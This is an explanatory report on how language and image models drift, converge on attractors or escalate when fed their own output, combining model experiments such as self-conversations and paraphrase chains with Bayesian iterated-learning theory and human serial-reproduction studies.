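# Escalation and attractors when language and image models are fed their own output

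## What happens when a model's output becomes its input

In iterated generation, a model's output becomes part of its own next input, or of another model's. Most descriptions of language and image models instead assume a single exchange, in which a person writes a prompt, the model returns a text or a picture, and the person decides what to do with it. Software agents use iterated generation when they revise their own plans, and so does any chatbot in a long conversation, since each reply depends on a transcript that the chatbot has partly written. Over many steps, the content can move far from where it began.

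TechRadar's *ChatGPT viral trend gone wrong* reported one such case. A Reddit user asked ChatGPT for an exact replica of a photograph of the actor Dwayne Johnson, then for a replica of the replica, and so on 101 times. The clothes changed, then the mouth, and the final image was an abstract muddle with no recognisable person.

The other case is a conversation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a public report on the new model's behaviour, describes conversations between two copies of the model that were given almost no instructions. The copies usually started with philosophy and moved on to profuse thanks. By 30 turns, most of the conversations had turned to the theme of cosmic unity, with Sanskrit, emoji and blank space standing for silence. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) lists newer models from other companies, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek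 V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, among those that reach this state in the first half of a dialogue and stay in it.

The picture lost nearly everything it started with, while one element of the conversation kept growing. *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, treats image-copying chains and the Claude conversations as the same phenomenon, in which a tiny bias accumulates because every step builds on the last. That may be right, but the two loops are built quite differently, and some of what looks like a model's bias could come from the loop's design.

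### How a model produces its output

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words; for Claude they average about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The software picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. The text available to the model is its context, and the context window is the maximum length of that text.

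Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the step as a formula. The model gives each candidate token a score z, and the chance of drawing that token is proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. If there are only two candidates and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring token is drawn 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As T approaches zero, its chance approaches 100%. Even a single reply is produced by a loop, since each token becomes input for the next, and iterated generation adds a larger loop around that one.

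Training determines the scores. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) stresses that a chat is still one document for the model, in which the user's words fill some of the labelled turns and the model writes a likely continuation for the others. When two copies of a chatbot talk, each therefore receives the other's words where a person's would normally be, and nobody else is in the document to change the subject.

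Pictures can also pass through such a loop. ChatGPT accepts and returns pictures, so its output can go straight back in. A loop can also join an image generator to a model that describes images. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) gave a text prompt to the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, then told LLaVA to describe the resulting picture in vivid, artistic terms in at most 50 words. This description was the only information passed from one picture to the next. It became the next prompt, and the cycle ran 100 times.

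### Kinds of loop

The context-update rule determines what the model sees at the next step. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, treats it as a component of the loop separate from the model. Most experiments use one of three rules.

Under the simplest rule, the model receives only the last output and whatever instruction the experimenter repeats each time. This produces a transmission chain, in which each person or model instance receives only what the one before produced. A detail that drops out at the third step can return at the fourth only by luck. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) defines the chain for text as text(i+1) = LLM(task, text(i)), where the task might be to rephrase the text or to continue it. The loop between Stable Diffusion XL and LLaVA follows the same rule, and the 101 replicas appear to have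 followed it too.

Under a whole-history rule, each output is added to the end of a growing text, and the model reads all of it. That text always includes the starting text, which might keep the loop from drifting, but it also includes every phrase the model has already repeated. Real systems often keep only the most recent part. Kaplanski ran one such loop with a memory of 12,000 characters and again with the full history, inserting foreign text partway through. The insertion had a lasting effect far more often when the loop kept the full history.

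A dialogue also accumulates text, but in labelled turns, with another party's words between the model's own. Loops can also be sorted by who that other party is. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) call a conversation between two copies of one model self-play and one between two different models mixed-play. In ordinary use the other party is a person, who can get bored, object or leave.

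Generating text doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers set by training, so in all of these loops any change from one step to the next comes through the context. Retraining models on generated data does change the weights, and rarer kinds of content gradually disappear from what the models produce. Researchers call this model collapse, and it is outside the subject of this report.

### Drift, attraction and escalation

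Drift is cumulative change in content, in any direction, over the steps of a loop. Escalation is drift in which a measured quality, such as intensity, toxicity or certainty, keeps rising above its starting level. Both terms describe a single run, while convergence means that several runs with different starting points end up close together. An attractor is a kind of content that a loop tends to reach from many starting points and then stay near. Its basin is the set of starting points from which the loop ends up there.

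A loop can have more than one basin. Perez and colleagues scored texts for positivity and found that chains of most models settled around a single value, but chains of two Llama 3 models split into two groups, roughly as we would expect if there were two basins.

The simplest attractor is a fixed point, an output that the loop returns unchanged. In a two-step cycle, the loop alternates between two outputs. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini repeatedly paraphrase a sentence about the filibuster. In the seventh round, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard to prevent" a majority from dominating. In the eighth it "acts as a protection to stop" the majority, and in the ninth it serves as a safeguard again.

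Repetition, in which the same wording comes back, is easy to confuse with convergence. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-4o-mini reprocessing 450 paragraphs for 50 rounds each. Whole paragraphs seldom recurred word for word, although individual sentences often did. A loop may also converge on storm-lit lighthouses without ever drawing the same lighthouse twice. Farid points out that under a whole-history rule the context can never repeat exactly, because it grows at every step. Calling such a loop stuck therefore describes only its recent text.

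Some loops never settle. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) distinguishes contractive loops, which end up in one region of meaning, from oscillatory loops, which cycle among a few regions, and exploratory loops, which keep moving. Tacheny's paraphrasing loops contracted. This probably doesn't contradict Wang's two-step cycles, because Tacheny measured meaning and Wang and colleagues measured wording. A loop that alternates between two phrasings of the same sentence would stay in one place by Tacheny's measure and cycle between two by Wang's. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) describes a small model that received its own next-token probabilities as input instead of a sampled token. The result was periodic or chaotic, depending on the settings.

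A toy calculation shows how attraction differs from escalation. Let x be some quality of a text, say its enthusiasm on a numerical scale, and let each step of the loop follow the rule

x(next) = 2 + 0.5x.

If each step of a loop halves a text's enthusiasm score and adds 2, a score that starts at 0 runs 0, 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75, and so on towards 4. A score that starts at 10 runs 10, 7, 5.5, 4.75, 4.375, also towards 4. The fixed point is 4, because half of 4 plus 2 is 4, and each step halves the distance to it. Since 4 is a middling score, the loop raises low scores and lowers high ones, so someone who watched only one of these runs would see it only make texts more enthusiastic or only calm them down.

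An attractor need not be extreme, and quite a few of the known ones are dull. Toxicity in the chains of Perez and colleagues fell quickly to nearly zero, and the image loops of Hintze and colleagues drifted to the look of stock photography. A loop escalates only if its attractor lies above the starting point or it has no attractor. For example, if each step multiplies by 1.5 instead of 0.5 and then adds 2, a start of 0 gives 2, 5, 9.5, 16.25 and keeps growing without limit.

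The toy example also shows why a bias measured in one step is a poor guide to the hundredth step. From 0, the first step adds 2. If every step added 2, the value would be 20 after ten steps, but it is just under 4. From 10, the first step subtracts 3. The size and direction of the push depend on where the text already is. This is a gap in the argument that tiny biases accumulate until the result is extreme. They do accumulate, but how far they go depends on whether the push weakens along the way, which can't be determined from a single exchange.

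Perez and colleagues estimate attractors with a formula of the same form. They fit a straight line that predicts the value of a text property after 50 steps from its value in the original text. If the line has intercept I and slope s, and s lies between −1 and 1, the attractor is I/(1 − s), which for the toy is 2/0.5 = 4. They call 1 − s the attractor's strength. At a strength of 1, the starting text doesn't affect the outcome, and at 0 there is no pull. A straight line can give only one attractor, so the method will miss cases with more than one, like the two groups of Llama chains.

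### Three explanations for any drift

When a loop drifts, the cause may lie in the model, in the construction of the loop, or in chance.

Where a loop ends probably depends on the model, since its training determines which continuations are likely. If so, different models in the same loop should end in different places, and one model should keep ending in the same place. Ko and Geiping found this pattern in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that places texts of similar content near one another. When models debated themselves, the debates began in a shared region and then separated by model. They still separated when Ko and Geiping replaced the roles of supporter and opposer with neutral ones. When they repeated selected debates with new random draws, the debates returned to comparable regions.

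A loop's construction is everything the experimenter chose: the instruction, the context-update rule, length limits, and whether anyone may stop. Tacheny kept the model the same and changed only the instruction. The outputs settled down when the model paraphrased repeatedly, but kept changing and formed no stable cluster when it negated repeatedly. Kaplanski concludes that the stability of such loops "is not a property of the model alone", although the experiments used two small models from one company.

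Chance affects every token drawn, so even a loop with no preferred direction will wander. Similarly, a hundred steps of plus one or minus one, each decided by a coin toss, typically end about ten units from the start. Kaplanski measured the effect in the loop with the 12,000-character memory by running it twice from the same prompt with no interference. About 35% of the time, the two runs ended in different clusters of similar text. This rate is the stochastic floor. To support a claim that an intervention redirected a loop, the rate of different endings has to be higher than this. The exact figure depends on how finely the text is divided into clusters.

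The 101 replicas of Dwayne Johnson came from a single run of one system. Small copying errors would be enough to lose the face, since the model never sees the original again, and only more runs could show whether the abstract muddle at the end is an attractor or just where that chain happened to go. The Claude conversations are better evidence. Anthropic counted words in 200 of them and found "consciousness" in every one, so chance can't explain their common direction. The experiment's setup is harder to rule out as a cause. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation whenever they chose, they stopped after about seven turns. These conversations still contained much philosophy and gratitude, but they usually didn't reach the silence and the Sanskrit.

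## Theory: when repetition preserves, amplifies or erases a bias

Much of the theory about such loops comes from research on how people pass on stories, skills and languages. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that people usually reconstruct what they learn, rather than simply copying it, using what they heard and what they already know and care about. People with similar minds therefore tend to alter it in similar ways. If each teller of a folktale drops a detail that is hard to remember, the changes add up, and versions that began far apart can end up close together. This idea is the core of cultural attraction theory. Other theories of cultural change start from faithful copying, with occasional errors that act like mutations. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, calls Sperber's approach transformative and the alternative preservative, and reports a consensus that a full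 account needs both.

For Sperber, an attractor is a statistical pattern in these changes, and it "does not physically 'attract' anything". A separate cause has to explain why the changes lean one way. Likewise, calling cosmic unity an attractor of the Claude conversations describes where they go without explaining why.

Buskell finds that researchers have used the word "attractor" for four different things: a tendency to alter content in a patterned way, a point around which variants cluster, a variant that becomes more common, and an equilibrium. These often coincide, but they can differ, as in a model by Nicolas Claidière and Sperber. In the model, people smoke between 0 and 30 cigarettes a day, and each newcomer picks an older smoker to learn from, then alters the habit a little. These alterations tend towards 5 and 25 cigarettes. If newcomers pick their role models at random, the population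 gathers around those two numbers. If they strongly prefer role models who smoke 10 a day, it gathers around 10, even though the alterations don't tend towards 10.

A loop can end up somewhere other than where its participants push it. Among the possible causes, Buskell separates how people reconstruct what they learn from what they have reason to adopt (the Qing dynasty imposed the Manchu haircut on pain of death) and from their surroundings (nobody makes pots where there is no clay). In a loop of models, a 50-word limit on captions resembles the lack of clay, because it would affect any model in that position.

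### Iterated learning as a Markov chain

Cultural attraction theory is mostly verbal, but researchers who study the evolution of language have a version that allows calculation, called iterated learning. Each learner picks up a language from examples that an earlier learner produced, then produces examples for the next. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, reviews computer simulations of this from the late 1990s onwards. They began with random pairings of signals and meanings, and over the generations the pairings became systematic, with parts of a signal standing for parts of a meaning. Up to a point, this happened faster when each learner saw fewer examples. Kirby calls this limit on the examples passed to each learner the bottleneck. A sceptic could answer that the programmers had unknowingly built a bias toward systematic languages into the learning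 algorithms, and it was hard to say exactly what biases those algorithms had.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, stated the learners' biases as numbers and treated the process as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A transmission chain fits this description because each participant sees only the previous output.

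Imagine a loop that rewrites a text over and over. At each step a formal text has a 2% chance of turning casual, and a casual text has a 6% chance of turning formal. If many such loops run side by side, the mix stops changing when equal numbers cross in each direction. With f as the share of formal texts, that means

0.02f = 0.06(1 − f),

which gives f = 0.75. This settled mix is the chain's stationary distribution. It doesn't depend on how many texts were formal at the start. A text keeps switching between the two styles even after the mix has settled, and over a very long run it spends three quarters of its time in the formal one.

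In this example, the two styles survive a step 98% and 94% of the time, so someone who checked a single rewrite would probably call the loop faithful. The gap between the current mix and the settled mix shrinks by only 8% per step. If the chances of switching style were 0.1% and 0.9%, the settled share would be 90% formal, but closing nine tenths of the gap would take about 230 steps.

The starting point eventually stops affecting the chain's state only if the chain can get from every state to every other and doesn't cycle through them at fixed intervals. If there are two outputs that a loop always returns unchanged, it fails the first condition, because it stays at whichever one it reaches first. A loop that strictly alternates between two paraphrases fails the second. These results for finite chains don't directly apply to a loop that keeps its whole history, because its context never repeats.

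### Learners who sample end at their prior

The learners of Griffiths and Kalish follow Bayes' rule. A learner starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before any data arrive. On seeing data d, the learner multiplies the prior of each hypothesis h by the probability that h would have produced d, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h) / P(d).

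Bayes' rule gives the learner a posterior probability for each hypothesis. The learner then adopts one hypothesis and uses it to produce data for the next learner, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine which one to adopt. A sampler picks at random in proportion to the posterior, so it adopts a hypothesis with a posterior of 0.8 in 80% of cases. A maximiser always adopts the most probable hypothesis.

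Suppose there are two hypotheses, A with a prior of 0.6 and B with a prior of 0.4. Each learner passes on one signal, a or b, which matches its own hypothesis with probability r = 0.9. In 100 separate chains of samplers, 60 learners are currently at A and 40 at B, the same split as in the prior. On average, the 60 at A send 54 a-signals and 6 b-signals, while the 40 at B send 4 a-signals and 36 b-signals. Of the 58 a-signals, 54 come from A, so by Bayes' rule a learner who receives an a-signal adopts A with probability 54/58. The 58 learners who receive a-signals therefore produce an average of 54 learners at A. The 42 who receive b-signals adopt A with probability 6/42, which adds another 6. The next generation again has an average of 60 learners at A.

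The general proof uses the same calculation. If hypotheses occur in proportion to the prior, then data d occur with probability P(d), and the chance that the next learner adopts h is the sum of P(h|d)P(d) over all possible data. By Bayes' rule, each term equals P(d|h)P(h). Since the probabilities P(d|h) add up to 1 over all data, the sum is P(h). The prior is therefore a stationary distribution. If the chain meets the two conditions above, the prior is the only stationary distribution, and the chain converges to it from any starting point.

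A chain that starts at A has an 85% chance of being at A after one step, 76% after two and 60.4% after ten. For a chain that starts at B, the chances of being at A after the same numbers of steps are 22%, 36% and 59.4%. If r is only 0.55, both chains get as close to 60% in one step as they do here in ten. Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, state the general rule that the less informative the data, the faster the chain reaches the prior. But samplers settle at 60% for every r between 0.5 and 1, and the amount of information only affects how long this takes. At r = 1 the signal is never wrong and the chain stays where it started.

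The first input has a little less influence on each new learner, while every learner applies the prior again. This is a precise version of the idea that a small bias builds up over many copies, but the bias grows only until it matches the prior. Samplers with a 60% preference for A will end up at A 60% of the time, however long the chain runs.

Calling A an attractor would be odd here, because at r = 0.9 a chain keeps switching indefinitely between A and B, staying at A for about seven steps on average and at B for four or five. A single run looks settled only if the prior puts nearly all its weight on one kind of content.

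### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

If the learners in the same example are maximisers instead of samplers, they adopt A after an a-signal at any r above 0.5. After a b-signal, they compare 0.6(1 − r), the weight of A, with 0.4r, the weight of B. At r = 0.55 the weights are 0.27 and 0.22, so every learner adopts A whatever the signal, and the long-run share of A is 1.0. At r = 0.9 the weights are 0.06 and 0.36, so the learner follows the signal. One signal in ten is wrong in either direction, so the chain spends half its time at each hypothesis, and the share of A is 0.5.

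So the same prior of 0.6 becomes a certainty in one case and disappears in the other. The outcome switches at r = 0.6, where the signal is exactly as strong as the prior. A prior of 0.51 would also become a certainty, but only if r were below 0.51. With a single signal, repetition amplifies a bias only when the evidence is weaker than the prior.

The rule is less simple with more signals, because they can contradict each other. The prior's effect then depends on how often the evidence is inconclusive, and adding data can make that more common. If each learner passes on two signals at r = 0.9, they disagree 18% of the time, and the next learner then follows the prior, which favours A. A chain at A leaves only if both signals are wrong (a probability of 1%), while a chain at B leaves if even one is wrong (19%). The long-run share of A is therefore 0.19/0.20, or 0.95. With three signals there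 can be no tie, and the share returns to 0.5. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, report a similar jump for maximisers with priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three hypotheses. With one data point per generation, the chain visited each hypothesis a third of the time. With two, the shares were about 0.83, 0.15 and 0.03.

Evidence also fails to decide between two hypotheses when they mostly predict the same things. Griffiths and Kalish give a formula for two languages that agree about some objects and differ about others. If the languages agree on half of the objects learners talk about, and speakers make errors 5% of the time, learners who always choose the most probable language end up speaking the favoured one about 95% of the time. This holds for any prior probability of the favoured language between 0.5 and 0.95.

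Simon Kirby, Mike Dowman and Thomas Griffiths made this the centre of a 2007 paper on how much of language is innate. *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, their earlier conference version, describes a toy language with four meanings, each taking one of four endings. Only four of the 256 possible languages use the same ending throughout. The learners' prior slightly favours regularity, so a fully regular language is about 1.7 times as probable as one with four different endings. The four regular languages together have 2.3% of the prior probability, but in a chain of maximisers they have 58% of the long-run distribution when each learner sees ten examples, and 84% when each sees three.

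In this model, the strength of the prior hardly matters as long as it ranks the languages in the same order. *Simulating Language 8*, a set of lecture slides by Kirby, compares two settings. By the formula in the conference paper, a fully regular language is 24 times as probable as a fully irregular one at the first setting, but only about 1.16 times as probable at the second. Maximisers turn both into the same strong preference for regular languages. So we can't conclude from a loop's firm convergence that the model has a strong bias, because in chains of this sort a preference too weak to notice in single outputs would be enough to cause it.

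### Several speakers, or learners who differ

Learners who sample a hypothesis instead of picking the best one can also amplify a bias if they learn from more than one speaker. Kirby's conclusion that transmission amplifies biases "if (and only if)" learners pick the best hypothesis is therefore too strong. In *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009), each sampler heard three utterances with an error rate of 5%. When all three came from one person, the share of the favoured grammar settled at its prior of 0.6. When each came from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation, one grammar took over almost completely. When the grammars started with equal shares, a prior of just 0.51 led to a share of 0.978.

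This happens because Smith's learners have to settle on one grammar for everything they hear. Suppose a learner hears two utterances from one grammar and one from the other. The ratio is only 2 to 1, but a learner who thinks all three came from the same speaker should favour the majority grammar by 19 to 1, because the alternative requires one more error (0.95/0.05 = 19). The more common grammar therefore tends to become more common still. With a prior of 0.6, the favoured grammar won if its initial share was above about 0.45 and lost if it was below. The process therefore has two basins of attraction, although a single chain of the same learners would lose the influence of its starting point. Smith notes that more sophisticated learners who allow for a mixed sample might behave differently.

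The theorem about samplers also assumes that everyone in the chain has the same prior. Chains reveal the learners' priors under this assumption, but it is often unrealistic, according to *When Extremists Win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018). *Model 16*, a tutorial with simulation code, reproduces one of the paper's cases, in which half the learners weakly prefer high numbers and half strongly prefer low ones. The chain doesn't settle at the average of the two priors, because the more certain learners have more influence. In another simulation, 95% of the learners are maximisers with no preference, and the 5% with an extreme preference skew the entire chain. Copies of one model satisfy the assumption fairly well if they get the same instructions. Two different models in conversation don't, so by this reasoning the one with the stronger tendencies should have more influence over where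 they end up.

### Temperature lies between the two

Temperature suggests a way to compare a language model with samplers and maximisers. Suppose learners raise each posterior probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescale before they choose. At T = 1 they are samplers, and as T approaches zero they become maximisers. In the example with priors of 0.6 and 0.4, the long-run share of A is as follows.

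| How the learner chooses | r = 0.55 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 (sampler) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| T = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| T → 0 (maximiser) | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Lowering the temperature therefore amplifies the prior when signals are weak and erases it when they are strong. It should make the final outputs more uniform in a loop that passes on little information, such as one with very short captions, but might mainly preserve the starting content in a loop that copies closely.

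The comparison is only rough, because temperature in a language model acts on each token, while the learners in the theory choose a whole hypothesis at once. Suppose a model starts a sentence with "The" 60% of the time and "A" 40% of the time. "The" has two equally likely continuations and "A" has only one, so the most probable full sentence begins with "A", at 40% against 30% for each of the others. A model that always takes the most probable next token will still begin with "The". So a temperature near zero doesn't make a language model a maximiser over whole texts. A temperature of 1 doesn't guarantee a sampler either, since post-training may already have concentrated the probabilities on a few answers.

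### Typical content and extreme content

A long enough chain of samplers produces the same mix of outputs as a learner who has seen no input. Suppose 1% of the stories a model writes from scratch are violent. Then 1% of the stories at the hundredth step should be violent, whether or not the first story was. Maximisers would probably make violence rarer still, since they favour what is already most probable. Amplification in this theory means that a favoured hypothesis turns up more often, not that the content becomes more intense than anything the learner would otherwise produce. The theory fits the bland endings of many text and image loops well, but it doesn't by itself explain a loop that becomes more and more extreme.

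One exception is a learner that expects extremes. In *Model 16*, each learner hears ten sentences and estimates how often the verb comes before the subject. The prior strongly favors languages that always or never do this. Each chain starts with five sentences of each type. After one generation the result still looks like an even mix, but after 20 generations nearly every chain has either zero or ten sentences with the verb before the subject. The chains split evenly between the two extremes, so the average across chains stays at five and doesn't show the change.

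A prior can also be more extreme than the starting text. If a model tends to write effusive thanks when nobody gives it a task, a conversation that starts with dry philosophy will become more effusive as it approaches the prior. This will look like escalation, but it should level off at the model's usual degree of effusiveness.

Growth past the model's usual level needs another mechanism. The simplest is a step that intensifies whatever it receives. If each turn multiplies the intensity of a text by 1.1, an intensity of 1 becomes 2.6 after 10 turns, 6.7 after 20 and 17.4 after 30. The result depends heavily on the gain. At 1.05 per turn the factor after 30 turns is 4.3, and at 1.2 it is 237, though it would be hard to tell 1.05 from 1.1 by reading a single reply. This growth can't continue forever. With a gain of 1.1 and a scale that stops at 10, the text reaches the top on turn 25, stays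 there, and then looks like any other attractor. The gain might come from the model, for example from a tendency to answer enthusiasm with slightly more enthusiasm, or from an instruction, repeated at every step, to make the text more vivid.

In a conversation, each party can have its own gain, and intensity grows when the product of the gains is above 1. Two speakers who each outdo the other by 5% raise the intensity by about 10% per exchange. If one speaker adds 30% to whatever comes in and the other takes off 20%, the intensity still grows, since 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. If the second speaker takes off 30% instead, the product is 0.91 and the intensity falls. So a model that escalates with a copy of itself may well be harmless with a calmer partner, and an excitable partner might cause escalation in a model that never escalates alone.

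The other possibility is selection. Suppose a model writes four variations on a text at every step, and someone keeps the one that scores highest for excitement. Each variation is as likely to score lower than the original as higher, and the differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The best of four is on average about 1.03 points higher than the original, so after 30 steps the score has risen by about 31 points, even though the model has no leaning towards excitement. If the model also pulls each text halfway back to its usual level, the rise stops at about 2.06 points, where the pull and the selection balance. The smokers who gathered around 10 cigarettes are a similar case. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, describe culture in terms of attraction and regard it as selectional only under certain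 circumstances. This seems a sensible starting point for loops of models, since a plain transmission chain has no selection unless a person or a scoring program chooses among the outputs.

These mechanisms imply different outcomes for a run that starts at a high level. With a pull towards the prior, the level should fall. With a constant gain, it should rise until something stops it. With selection, the direction depends on the selection rule, and the push should disappear if the rule is removed.

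### Whether models have priors

All of this assumes Bayesian learners, and a language model may not be one. It doesn't list hypotheses, weigh them and adopt one, at least not in any way we can observe from outside. Griffiths and Kalish don't claim that people do this either. In their account, the prior "simply collects together all of the factors" that make a hypothesis easy or hard to adopt, including knowledge from other areas and limits on memory. The theorem should therefore be informative about any learner that behaves roughly as if it followed Bayes' rule. In that sense, a model's prior would include its pretraining, its post-training and the instructions in its context.

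A harder problem is that the proof requires learners to be right about how their data were produced. In the example with 100 chains, the total came back to 60 because the learners' estimate of 54/58 was the true fraction. If they had misjudged how reliable the signals were, it might not have. Ferdinand and Zuidema found that samplers stop matching their prior when the data come from two learners with different hypotheses, because no single hypothesis describes such a mixture. It isn't clear that a model paraphrasing a text estimates where the text came from at all. Its next-token probabilities may also be inconsistent with one another in ways that no prior could produce.

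The claim that loops converge to a model's prior is circular if we infer the prior only from where the loops end. To test the claim, we need to measure the prior separately, for example from a thousand texts that the model writes from scratch, and compare it with the hundredth step of chains that began from other texts. Even then, a mismatch would be hard to interpret, because the instructions to write from scratch and to paraphrase may elicit different priors.

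The alternative is to drop the prior and treat the loop as a map applied repeatedly. The general results on Markov chains hold for any way of learning and producing, as Griffiths and Kalish explain before they introduce Bayes' rule. The example of formal and casual texts above needed only two measured rates. An attractor here is a fixed point of the map, or a stationary distribution if the map involves chance. The regression by Perez and colleagues estimates attractors in a similar way. This approach applies equally well to a model, a person or a program that picks the highest score.

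But this approach explains less. The fixed point depends on the entire loop, including the instruction and the context-update rule, so a new instruction creates a new map that has to be measured again. Where the Bayesian account holds, it predicts the end state from the learner alone, and it predicts that changing how much information gets through will affect only the speed. This strong claim is easy to test on models by running the same chain with short and long messages and checking whether it ends in the same place.

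## Experiments with chains of people

In the 1910s the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett asked people to read a short text and write it down from memory 15 to 30 minutes later. The next person did the same with that version, and so on. Bartlett called this method serial reproduction and described it in his book *Remembering* (1932). The transmission chains that researchers now build with language models derive directly from this method.

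### Retelling and the pull of the familiar

Bartlett's best-known text is *The War of the Ghosts*, a Native American folktale that British readers found hard to follow. Near the end, a wounded man falls down and something black comes out of his mouth. Wagoner's *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* reprints one chain's retellings of this moment. The black thing first rushed out of the man's mouth, then flew out, and then became his soul, which "fled black". In later versions his soul passed from him, then his spirit left the world, and finally he died. Each change is small and fairly sensible, and some make the next one more likely. For example, a reader who is told that something black flew out of a dying man's mouth can easily take it for his soul.

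Drawings changed too. One chain began with an Egyptian hieroglyph of an owl and ended with a black cat. The third person reversed and doubled the line of the wing, which made it look a bit like a tail. Later people moved the tail down to where a cat's tail would be, and added whiskers and a ribbon with a bow. A slip of the pen probably started the change toward a cat, and later people completed it using what they knew about cats.

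The usual names for these changes come from Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, who studied rumours in the 1940s by having people pass a description of a picture along a line. Levelling means the account gets shorter. In their experiments, about 70% of the details disappeared in the first five or six tellings. Sharpening means the few details left become more prominent, and assimilation means the account shifts towards what the tellers already expect. Bartlett had described much the same changes in different terms. Names and titles dropped out, one incident came to dominate the story, and people explained or left out whatever didn't fit it.

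Bartlett published selected chains with no statistics, and the psychologist Henry Roediger later complained that the book doesn't contain a single true experiment. Wagoner defends the method as a close study of individual cases, which was normal at the time. But a single chain can't show that other chains would go the same way. In one of Bartlett's, a mask-like drawing labelled "portrait d'homme" turned into an ordinary face over nine copies. *Bartlett’s schema theory*, by Carbon and Albrecht, reports five experiments with this drawing and others like it, and none showed a systematic move towards faces. In the largest, 177 students copied one another's drawings from memory over six rounds. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average likeness to a face fell from 4.0 to 3.3. The chains' final averages still depended on the starting drawing, ranging from 2.5 to about 4.7.

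It isn't clear that strange material changes much more than familiar material when people pass it on. Bartlett gave men who followed cricket a newspaper report of a match, and they made almost every possible error. When 80 psychology students passed on both the folktale *The War of the Ghosts* and a familiar urban legend about a vanishing hitchhiker, in 16 chains of five, their versions kept on average 21% of the details of the folktale and 24% of those of the legend. The two stories lost detail at a similar rate along the chain. Textbooks often credit Bartlett with the view that memory always distorts, but Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that he never held it.

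A 2007 experiment by Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky gives better evidence for the pull towards the familiar. They had 288 students learn how the height of one bar depends on the width of another. A student saw a width, guessed the height, and then saw the right answer. After 50 rounds, the student gave 50 more answers without correction, and these became the training examples for the next student. There were 32 chains of nine people. Eight chains started from a rising straight line, eight from a falling line, eight from a U-shaped curve, and eight from randomly paired widths and heights.

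Within a few generations, 28 of the 32 chains had arrived at a rising straight line. Three others settled on a falling line, and one hadn't settled by the end. This is the human result closest to the theorem that a chain of samplers ends at its prior. Earlier experiments had already shown that people learn rising lines most easily, so the prior doesn't have to be inferred from where the chains ended, which would be circular. But those experiments didn't give exact probabilities. Samplers with a strong preference for rising lines would end up there most of the time, but so could maximisers with a weak preference. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the chains reproduced people's preference or amplified it.

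### How a balanced message becomes alarming

A rising line is an endpoint for a chain of students, so to find escalation we need a quality that can keep increasing. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied how alarming people made triclosan sound. Triclosan is a controversial antibacterial agent that only one participant had heard of. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six articles that gave different views of it, then talked about it with the second person for as long as they liked. The second talked to the third, and so on. The chains had between 7 and 12 people, and the analysis covers the first ten positions.

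In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next conversation and 3 reached the end, all of them distorted. People later in the chain added seven new pieces, two of which survived. The chains also became less alike. For any two chains, the share of one message's content that was missing from the other rose from 53% at the first position to 87% at the tenth. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding. This divergence is the reverse of what happened with the bars, perhaps because each chain could keep only a few of the 61 available pieces of information and nothing made them all keep the same ones.

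The tone held up better than the facts. Two coders marked every sentence as alarming, reassuring or neutral. According to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, the tenth speaker made about 24% as many alarming statements as the first, but only 11% as many reassuring ones. If a message started with equal numbers of alarming and reassuring statements, about 69% of those remaining would therefore be alarming. The chain amplified the share of alarming statements relative to reassuring ones, even though the number of alarming statements fell sharply.

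In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) had 154 people in 14 chains pass on written messages about either nuclear energy, which people tend to dread, or food additives, which worry them less. The first person in each chain read articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. Across all positions in the chains, 74% of the evaluative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives.

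The messages became more negative along the chain, but when Jagiello and Hills tested the topics separately, the rise was statistically significant only for nuclear energy. They conclude that dreaded topics become negative faster, but their data don't really show this. The direct test found no significant difference in how the two topics changed along the chain (p = 0.62). The same underlying trend can easily produce a significant rise in one group and a non-significant one in the other, especially with seven chains in each. The safe conclusion is that people wrote more negatively about nuclear energy overall. A press release from the University of Warwick (2018) quotes the much broader claim that "Society is an amplifier for risk".

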